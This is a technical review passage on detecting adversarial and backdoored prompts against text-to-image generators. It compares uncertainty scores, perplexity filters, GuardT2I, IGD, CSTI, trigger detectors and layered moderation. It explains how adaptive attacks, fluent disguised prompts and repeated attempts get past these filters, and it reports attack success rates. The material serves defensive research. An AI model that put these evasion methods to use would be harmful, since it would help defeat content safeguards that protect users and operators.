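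PUNC may be a partial exception, because it compares a caption of the generated picture with the prompt. Some attackers avoid naming the forbidden subject to get past a text filter. If the caption mentions a dog and the prompt doesn't, the two will match poorly and PUNC's uncertainty should rise. But a prompt that openly describes the forbidden picture would match the caption, so PUNC's uncertainty would be low.

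### Components that share a mistake

Methods such as EMoE treat disagreement between components as a sign that none of them can be trusted, so they cannot detect a mistake that all the components make. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two prompts. Each number is one expert's output, and the right answer is 0.3 for both prompts.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean squared error |
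|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.255 |
| Experts agree on a wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.805 | 0.0001 | 0.255 |

The experts are equally wrong on average in the two rows, but the variance is about 2,000 times larger in the first. For experts with outputs $m_i$, mean $\bar m$ and right answer $m^*$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(m_i-m^*)^2=\mathrm{Var}(m_i)+(\bar m-m^*)^2$$

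EMoE measures only the first term on the right-hand side. Calculating the second term requires the correct answer, which nobody has for a generator's internal values.

Researchers usually make the members of an ensemble differ by training each one from a new random start or on a different sample of the data. Berry and colleagues instead use existing public models, so the differences depend on how the developers happened to build them. They acknowledge that disagreement is uninformative if the members behave almost identically. In their tests, scores from four members tracked image quality more consistently than scores from two or three.

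Whether experts share a weakness depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that certain actions caused high failure rates in all the models they compared, so the members of an ensemble of those models would often fail together. The same would be true of the prompts Glentis and colleagues selected for working across many systems. But systems that fail on the same prompt might fail in different ways. On the action prompts, generators with a CLIP text encoder tended to leave out the main object, while about a third of DeepFloyd's pictures contained all the main objects but with a strange or distorted appearance. If five generators each drew a different wrong number of stop signs, the variance would still be high.

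Jazbec and colleagues' generative uncertainty method is more vulnerable to shared mistakes because the model versions it compares use the same text encoder and differ only in the last layer.

### Attacks that take the detector into account

All the attacks so far aim only to change the picture. An adaptive attack also aims to get past the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, built such attacks against ten detectors for image classifiers and defeated every one. Against one of the detectors, they searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimised

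$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2+c\left[\ell(x')+\ell_{\text{det}}(x')\right]$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\ell$ is low when the classifier outputs the class the attacker wants, $\ell_{\text{det}}$ is low when the detector classifies the image as normal, and $c$ sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed.

One of the ten detectors used dropout uncertainty. It ran the classifier 30 times with different random parts switched off and measured how much the class probabilities $F_r(x)$ varied over the $L$ runs:

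$$U(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\lVert F_r(x)\rVert^2-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\rVert^2$$

If half the runs assign probability 1 to "cat" and the other half assign probability 1 to "dog", $U$ is 0.5. But if every run assigns probability 1 to "dog", $U$ is 0, even when the picture shows a cat.

The detector worked quite well against attackers who didn't know about it, catching 75% of the altered images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack then succeeded 98% of the time. They took many copies of the network with different parts switched off and searched for an image that all of the copies would misclassify in the same way. The uncertainty score fell because the copies agreed on the wrong answer, even though the attack did not include $U$ in its objective.

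Carlini and Wagner call dropout uncertainty the only defence they tested "that is not completely broken". It made attacks harder. The average distance between the original and altered images rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where the changes were becoming visible. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still couldn't see the difference.

Attackers did not need access to the exact network they were targeting. When Carlini and Wagner built altered MNIST images on one network and tried them on another trained on different data, 90% still fooled the second network. The rate rose to 98% when they increased the allowed distance from the original image to 4.23. Two networks trained on different images can therefore make the same mistake, although finding a shared mistake takes a larger change to the image.

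Their first adaptive attack on this detector was much less successful, and the detector still caught 60% of the images, because the attack used a badly chosen objective that the search could not optimise. A detector may therefore survive a tailored attack only because the attack was poor. This matters for *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021), which reports strong detection even of attacks customised to its method. Its detector uses the distribution of outputs from several hidden layers rather than a single uncertainty score, which may make it harder to fool. The result is encouraging, but other researchers would need to test the detector with their own attacks.

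### Do adversarial images leave the training distribution?

Carlini and Wagner also found evidence that a network's internal features for an adversarial image can be typical of its training data. One detector measured how close these features were to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, it rated the adversarial image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

Another detector found a difference between clean and attacked images on MNIST because of a quirk in the dataset. The border pixels of the digit images are almost always exactly zero, and the attack had changed them slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Prompt length may affect the results for PUNC in the same way, since it separates the test sets but is unrelated to the attack.

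### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate itself

Later researchers attacked the uncertainty estimate itself. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) considers an attacker who wants to change the estimate whether or not the classifier's answer is correct. Lowering the estimate can get a doubtful case past human reviewers, and raising it can overwhelm them with false alarms. An attacker could overwhelm an image generator's reviewers by submitting thousands of odd but harmless prompts.

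Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues review several methods of this kind in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*. In one, Galil and El-Yaniv lower a classifier's confidence in its correct answers and raise it in its wrong ones, without changing any of the answers. In another, Zeng and colleagues alter out-of-distribution images to make them appear familiar.

Ledda and colleagues then ask whether adversarial training helps. This is a standard defence in which developers train a classifier on attacked images with the correct labels. It isn't designed to protect uncertainty estimates, but they argue that it does so anyway. In their analysis of a two-class problem, let $z$ be the true probability of the first class and $\beta$ the strength of the attack. An ordinary classifier learns to output $z$, whereas an adversarially trained one learns to output

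$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1)$$

With $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, the output is 0.74, so the classifier is less confident than it should be. An attacker who wants to make it look certain must therefore raise its confidence further. Raising uncertainty is also harder, because uncertainty is highest at the boundary between classes and adversarial training makes that boundary harder to reach.

Ledda and colleagues measure how far an attacker can shift a model's uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that small changes to an image can produce. In a test on models that label every pixel of a photograph, the average difference was 2.64 for an ordinary model and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one. Entropy could range from 0 to 3.04, so an attacker could move the ordinary model's uncertainty across most of that range. The two models had different architectures, so adversarial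 training may not account for the whole gap.

Adversarial training does not fully protect uncertainty estimates. Ledda and colleagues tested six adversarially trained classifiers on images from ten classes that were absent from their training data. Before the attack, entropy separated these images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 82% to 84%. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255 lowered the AUROC to between 64% and 68% for five of the classifiers. For the sixth, it fell from 84.0% to 34.8%, which means that the classifier was generally more certain about the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones.

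These tests cover only entropy, which Ledda and colleagues treat as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. They point out that adversarially trained models with a proper estimate of epistemic uncertainty are hard to find.

### What carries over to image generators

Tests with a fixed set of attacks overstate how well a detector will work against an attacker who knows about it. UnlearnDiffAtk's objective had no term for PUNC or any other uncertainty score, so the AUROC of about 67% applies to attackers unaware of the detector.

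Like dropout, the noise seed is a source of randomness that an attack has to work despite, but this may not be much of an obstacle. Liu and colleagues kept the seed fixed while searching for an embedding to append to a prompt, and the embeddings they found still spoiled most pictures generated from other seeds.

Dropout uncertainty may not hinder attackers who write prompts as much as it hindered those who altered photographs. An attacker who alters a photograph has to keep it close to the original so that nobody notices, and this limit made dropout uncertainty a fairly good defence. Someone who writes a prompt to obtain a forbidden picture has no original to stay close to and can change every word. The limit applies to prompts only when the attacker alters somebody else's prompt or wants the text to keep its meaning.

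Other differences favour the defender. An attacker can't change words by tiny amounts, as they can with pixels, so they have fewer ways to lower the uncertainty score. Each attempt also takes more computation, because checking a candidate prompt against PUNC requires generating a picture and a caption. EMoE needs only one denoising step, which reduces the computation for the operator but also for an attacker who has a copy of the experts.

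An attacker may get past a detector simply by trying several prompts, without any adaptive search. If the detector catches half of all working prompts and the attacker tries ten of them, the chance that it blocks all ten is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, assuming the detections are independent. The chance is higher if the prompts are similar, because the detector would tend to catch or miss them together.

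It's harder to say what adversarial training would do for a generator. The nearest equivalent would be training on altered prompts paired with the right pictures. This might prevent some of the failures, but Ledda and colleagues' argument is about class probabilities, which a diffusion model doesn't output, so it gives no direct reason to expect better scores from PUNC or EMoE.

### Predicted responses

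The table shows what these arguments imply for each kind of attack. "Reconstruction" covers DDPM-OOD and LMD, and "low" means no higher than for a normal prompt. Only the three cells marked "Tested" are supported by results, all from Franchi and colleagues. The rest are inferences.

| Attack | 2XDM | Reconstruction | PUNC | EMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts altered with UnlearnDiffAtk | Tested: close to chance | Tested: mostly below chance | Tested: somewhat high, perhaps because of prompt length | high if the text is unfamiliar |
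| Fluent prompt, same mistake on most seeds | low | low | high | low if the experts share the mistake |
| Fluent prompt, mistake varies with the seed | high | low | high on the seeds that fail | uncertain |
| Safety-directed prompt that describes the picture openly | low | low | low | low |
| Safety-directed prompt that hides its subject | low | low | high | low if the wording is ordinary |
| Backdoor trigger | low | low | high if the picture contradicts the prompt | low if every expert has the backdoor |
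| Ordinary prompt with a searched noise seed | high if the second seed is good | high if the picture is distorted | high for that picture | uncertain |
| Adaptive attack on the score in question | low | low | low | low |

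## What other signals detect adversarial prompts?

Uncertainty scores detect attacks only indirectly, because they depend on what the generator has learned, not on the attacker's goal. Other detectors look more directly for odd text, a forbidden meaning, a forbidden image forming during generation, or a planted trigger. Researchers have tested these detectors much more often than uncertainty scores, though almost always on safety-directed attacks.

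### Odd text

A standard measure of odd text is perplexity. A language model reads the prompt one token at a time and gives each token $w_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter needs a threshold, but it doesn't need examples of attacks or access to the generator. *AdvI2I* (2024) reports that even simple text filters of this kind reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts by about 58% on average.

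Newer attacks have largely closed this gap. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) compared an older attack, Ring-A-Bell, with two versions of a newer one whose prompts read naturally. They measured perplexity and ran a gibberish detector, which classifies text as meaningful or not. Their reference prompts came from I2P, the set of 4,703 inappropriate prompts written by users of an image website.

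| Prompts | Mean perplexity | Flagged as gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference | 505 | 51% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 4,736 | 100% |
| Newer attack, two versions | 569 and 653 | 26% and 33% |

The gibberish detector flags prompts from the newer attack less often than prompts written by people. For a detector with only yes-or-no output, AUROC is (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2. This gives 74.5% for Ring-A-Bell but only 37.5% and 41% for the newer attack, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

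Half of the human-written prompts probably look like gibberish because many people write image prompts as strings of subjects, styles and artists' names instead of sentences. The reference prompts are not harmless, but harmless prompts from the same website are likely to have the same style and cause similar false alarms.

The mean perplexities don't show how many attacks a threshold would catch, because a few extreme prompts can dominate a mean. If 99 prompts had a perplexity of 100 and one had 40,600, the mean would be 505.

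Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a short piece of nonsense can go undetected in a long prompt. If 19 tokens each have a probability of 1/50 and one has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises from 50 to only about 82. A perplexity filter should catch prompts that are garbled throughout, but it could miss a few odd characters at the end of a long description, and it is unlikely to flag a fluent prompt such as "A photo of a cat fighting fish". It would also flag a Finnish caption if the language model had been trained on little Finnish.

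### Meaning recovered from the encoded prompt

A generator's text encoder can give a garbled prompt nearly the same encoding as a readable one. *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) exposes disguised requests by training a language model to turn the encoded prompt back into plain text. If the rule is "no dogs" and a string of nonsense has nearly the same encoding as "a dog on a sofa", the recovered text should mention the dog.

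GuardT2I then searches the recovered text for 25 forbidden words and measures how similar the text is to the original prompt. The prompt "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat" was recovered unchanged, with a similarity of 1.00. The published examples of unsafe prompts have similarities between 0.01 and 0.37.

The training set contained 10 million captions chosen at random from a collection not filtered for safety. It had no adversarial prompts, but it did include unsafe captions, so the language model could learn the words for forbidden content.

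GuardT2I's similarity check resembles PUNC's, but it runs before the image is generated. GuardT2I takes about 0.06 seconds, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 took nearly 18 seconds to generate an image on the same hardware. However, it cannot detect mistakes that arise after the text encoder. If the encoder itself loses an object, the object might also be missing from the recovered text, but the published tests cover only unsafe prompts.

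Most of GuardT2I's success comes from the similarity check. On four sets of unsafe prompts, the word list alone had an average AUROC of 59.7%, the similarity check alone 94.6%, and the two together 95.6%. Across all six sets in the main test, GuardT2I's AUROC ranged from 92.6% to 99.9% and averaged 96.8%.

One of the false-alarm figures from that test must be wrong. For prompts from an attack called P4D, the paper gives an AUROC of 98.4% and an FPR95 of 41.67%. If a detector has to flag 41.67% of normal prompts before it catches 95% of attacks, its AUROC cannot exceed

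$$1-0.05\times 0.4167=97.9\%$$

The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, which would make the true value 4.17%. Another group measured 4.5% when it tested GuardT2I on P4D prompts. Correcting the error would lower the average FPR95 over the six sets from 19.3% to about 13%.

GuardT2I's mistakes show that its similarity score also depends on how familiar a prompt's terms are. It flagged a harmless prompt containing a rare Indian-language term because the recovered text replaced the term with a garbled word. Yang, Gao and colleagues consider such false alarms less harmful, since the generator would struggle to draw the term anyway. But an operator who wants to help users with unfamiliar requests would instead block them as attackers. GuardT2I also let through a request for a fake news picture of a politician, because the recovered text matched the prompt and contained no forbidden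 word.

Attackers who optimised their prompts against both the GuardT2I detector and the generator succeeded in at most 24% of attempts. Up to 71% of their prompts got past the detector, but most of those no longer produced an unsafe picture.

### A forbidden picture taking shape

Detectors can also work inside the generator while it removes noise. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced IGD, a small classifier that takes the network's noise estimate at step 5 of 50 as input. The researchers trained it on 1,400 openly unsafe prompts from I2P and 1,400 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They then tested it on prompts from five attacks absent from its training data.

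This can work because a disguised prompt and an open one must eventually lead to similar pictures. At any step, the noise estimate implies an estimate of the finished latent:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c))}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

For a given noisy latent $z_t$, two prompts that imply the same picture must have the same noise estimate. Their encodings can differ, since many different texts can lead to the same picture. An attacker can therefore write a prompt whose encoding is far from that of an open request for the same picture, but the attack works only if the two prompts' noise estimates match.

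Yang, Shi and colleagues plotted the encoded prompts and noise estimates for openly sexual prompts and their Ring-A-Bell versions. The two sets of prompts formed separate groups when encoded, but their noise estimates overlapped strongly. The plots cover only one attack and one category, but the detection results are consistent with them. Across the five attacks, IGD's AUROC was between 97.4% and 99.0%, and its FPR95 between 6% and 8%.

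In the same study, GuardT2I had an average AUROC of 96.2% on disguised prompts but an accuracy of only 65.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Its scores ranked the prompts well, so the threshold was probably badly placed for these prompts. An operator has to choose the threshold in advance, and AUROC doesn't show how difficult that is.

IGD may also have learned to separate safe and unsafe prompts partly by their style, because its unsafe examples are prompts that people wrote for image generators and its safe examples are plain descriptions of photographs. PUNC may similarly separate vague prompts from normal ones by their length.

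I2P's labels make it more likely that some of IGD's accuracy comes from the style of the prompts. When people relabeled I2P for *JailbreakDiffBench*, they judged 36.3% of the prompts safe or irrelevant. IGD was 90.5% accurate on a test with equal numbers of I2P prompts and COCO captions. Even if all its errors were missed I2P prompts, it flagged 81% of the I2P prompts. If the test prompts were typical of I2P, it must have flagged at least 47% of those that people considered safe or irrelevant. Some of these flags may have been correct, because the annotators judged the text, and a harmless text can still produce an unsafe picture. Testing IGD on harmless prompts from the website I2P came from would show how much of its accuracy comes from style.

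*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent detector, CSTI. At each step, classifier-free guidance already runs the model with an empty prompt as well as the real one. CSTI subtracts the internal activations of the empty-prompt run from those of the real-prompt run, which should remove much of the irrelevant information from the noise seed. It then summarises the differences at steps 5, 10 and 15 and passes them to a linear classifier.

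CSTI needs a separate classifier for each generator and each forbidden concept. Each one learns from only 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless prompts, none of them attacks. To set the threshold, Li and colleagues compare a new prompt's score $s$ with the scores $s_i$ of $n$ other harmless prompts:

$$p_{\text{safe}}(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

With 200 harmless prompts and a limit of 0.075, CSTI stops generation if 14 or fewer of them scored at least as high as the new prompt. This keeps the expected false-alarm rate below 7.5%, as long as future harmless prompts resemble those 200.

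$p_{\text{safe}}$ measures how unusual a score is, not how uncertain the generator is. The underlying score measures resemblance to a forbidden concept, which can be high even when the generator has little uncertainty about what to draw. An ordinary uncertainty score should stay low in that case.

### The same detectors under equal conditions

Li and colleagues compared seven detectors on six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts, setting each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The collections contain both automated attacks and human-written prompts. They also measured false alarms on 1,600 harmless prompts that come close to a forbidden subject, taken from the over-refusal benchmark by Cheng and colleagues. The table gives results for five of the detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Latent Guard and GuardT2I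 both read the encoded prompt, but Latent Guard looks for forbidden concepts directly.

| | Unsafe caught, 1.4 | Unsafe caught, 3.5 | Near-forbidden flagged, 1.4 | Near-forbidden flagged, 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 25.0% | 25.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| Latent Guard | 40.3% | 42.8% | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| GuardT2I | 40.0% | 41.8% | 32.5% | 26.1% |
| IGD | 90.8% | 75.9% | 15.8% | 16.2% |
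| CSTI | 94.9% | 92.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |

Detectors that use the generator's internal values did much better than those that use the prompt or its encoding. CSTI had the best result in 37 of 40 combinations of generator and prompt collection, and it saved 61% to 72% of the generation time for prompts it blocked. But its designers ran the comparison, so an independent test might show a smaller lead.

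GuardT2I caught far fewer attacks in Li and colleagues' tests than in earlier ones. On P4D prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yang, Shi and colleagues found that it caught 95% of attacks with a 4.5% false alarm rate, while Li and colleagues found that it caught 47% with a 5% false alarm rate. The two groups may have used different harmless prompts to set the threshold, or different versions of GuardT2I or the P4D collection. A detection rate from one paper is therefore a poor guide to the rate an operator would get with other traffic.

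IGD held up better but was less reliable on new generators. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it detected 36.5% of the prompts in one nudity collection, while CSTI detected 98.1%.

The detectors might raise more false alarms in practice on harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones. Before the test, Li and colleagues adapted the trainable detectors to 200 other prompts from the same benchmark, including harmless prompts of this kind.

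A prompt can be close to a forbidden subject without being unfamiliar, such as one for a picture of a nurse at a blood drive. Unfamiliar prompts, such as one for an electron-microscope image of pollen, can be far from anything forbidden. Neither comparison separately tests harmless prompts about rare subjects or in rare languages. IGD and CSTI might well let these prompts through, since they detect particular content, but nobody seems to have measured this.

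### Planted triggers

Backdoors need different detectors, because a trigger may be ordinary text and the picture may break no safety rule. Some detectors look for a trigger's effect on the generator's cross-attention maps. Chen and colleagues explain that a trigger tied to one fixed object tends to make these maps unusually similar across triggered pictures. T2IShield looks for such abnormal patterns.

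NaviT2I, another detector, analyzes neuron activations in the first denoising steps. A single word that changes them abnormally may be a trigger. Both methods work best when the trigger is a particular word or character, since they can then trace the abnormal effect to part of the prompt.

*UFID* (2024) comes closest to using an uncertainty score as a detector, but it treats low uncertainty as the sign of an attack. For diffusion models that take no prompt, it adds several random patterns to the starting noise and measures how much the resulting pictures differ. A clean input should give varied pictures, while a triggered one keeps producing the attacker's target. For text-to-image generators, UFID changes the prompt and again flags unusually similar pictures.

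2XDM would give those similar pictures a low uncertainty score and let them through. To catch both backdoors and erratic failures, an operator would have to flag prompts at both ends of the scale. That would create a new kind of false alarm, because UFID might flag a default image, such as the one Midjourney produces for "pagpag", as a backdoor.

Attackers have already found ways around these signals. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that low output diversity and similar fixed clues fail against newer backdoors, and instead proposes tracking how the attention maps change during denoising. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) tests the generator by strengthening or weakening its cross-attention and observing the response. It finds that existing detectors are much less effective when the trigger is implicit.

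T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I had high detection rates on earlier backdoors, but their rates fell to as little as 2% to 25.8% on the backdoor by Chen and colleagues, which responds to a prompt's meaning instead of its wording. No single word triggers this backdoor, and its target contains several objects, which spreads the attention out.

None of this suggests that a trigger detector would catch an adversarial prompt on an unaltered generator. Such a prompt exploits associations the generator learned in normal training, so there may be no planted association for the detector to find.

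### Complete moderation systems

A real service usually combines several filters, and each one affects what reaches the next. *JailbreakDiffBench* tested prompt filters on their own, then put two filters around a generator. The first test used 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 unsafe prompts and 2,000 jailbreak prompts. The table shows results on jailbreak prompts from an attack called MMA-Diffusion.

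| Prompt filter | Jailbreak prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.7% | 0.1% |
| Text classifier | 98.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 97.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 54.8% |

The best filter depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose again that 100 prompts in 100,000 are adversarial. GPT-4o-mini would catch 98 or 99 and raise about 13,700 false alarms, so one alarm in 141 would be real. OpenAI's moderation service would catch 71 and raise about 140 false alarms, so one alarm in three would be real. PUNC, on the more likely reading of its results, would catch 51 and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms. This comparison is rough because the test sets differ. The language models tested are also old, and newer ones may do better.

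The filters still caught most of the benchmark's jailbreak prompts when the non-dictionary words were removed, so odd text was not the main reason they were caught. The text classifier caught 93.7% of these versions. GPT-4o's rate fell more than the classifier's, from 99.1% to 87.5%.

The complete system places GPT-4o-mini before the generator and an image filter called Multihead Detector after it. On its own, the image filter caught 53.5% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless ones. The researchers then ran five attacks on 400 unsafe prompts. The table gives the range over the seven generators with published results.

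| Attack | Got past both filters | Confirmed by people as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| DACA | 54.0–58.5% | 4.3–8.0% |
| PGJ | 49.8–52.3% | 1.3–5.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | 6.8–8.3% | 6.3–8.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.3–5.3% | 4.0–5.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.5–0.8% | 0–0.5% |

DACA and PGJ, which use a language model to write their prompts, got past the filters about half the time. But most of their pictures were harmless, so counting every prompt that got through as a successful attack would overstate the danger about tenfold. Ring-A-Bell almost never got through. The researchers attribute this to the random tokens in its prompts, which a language model easily detects.

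### Combining uncertainty with other signals

No published study appears to combine a prompt-level uncertainty score with any of these detectors. Combining them makes sense in principle because the two approaches should miss different attacks. GuardT2I, IGD and CSTI were built to find unsafe requests, while PUNC might detect harmless-looking failures, such as an image that lacks the cat its prompt asked for.

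Adding a second filter also adds false alarms. If two independent filters each flag 5% of harmless prompts, blocking everything that either one flags will block 9.75% of them. The first filter might catch just as many extra attacks on its own if the operator lowered its threshold until it flagged 9.75% of harmless prompts. To show that uncertainty adds anything, a study would have to compare the combined filters with the best single detector at the same false-alarm rate.
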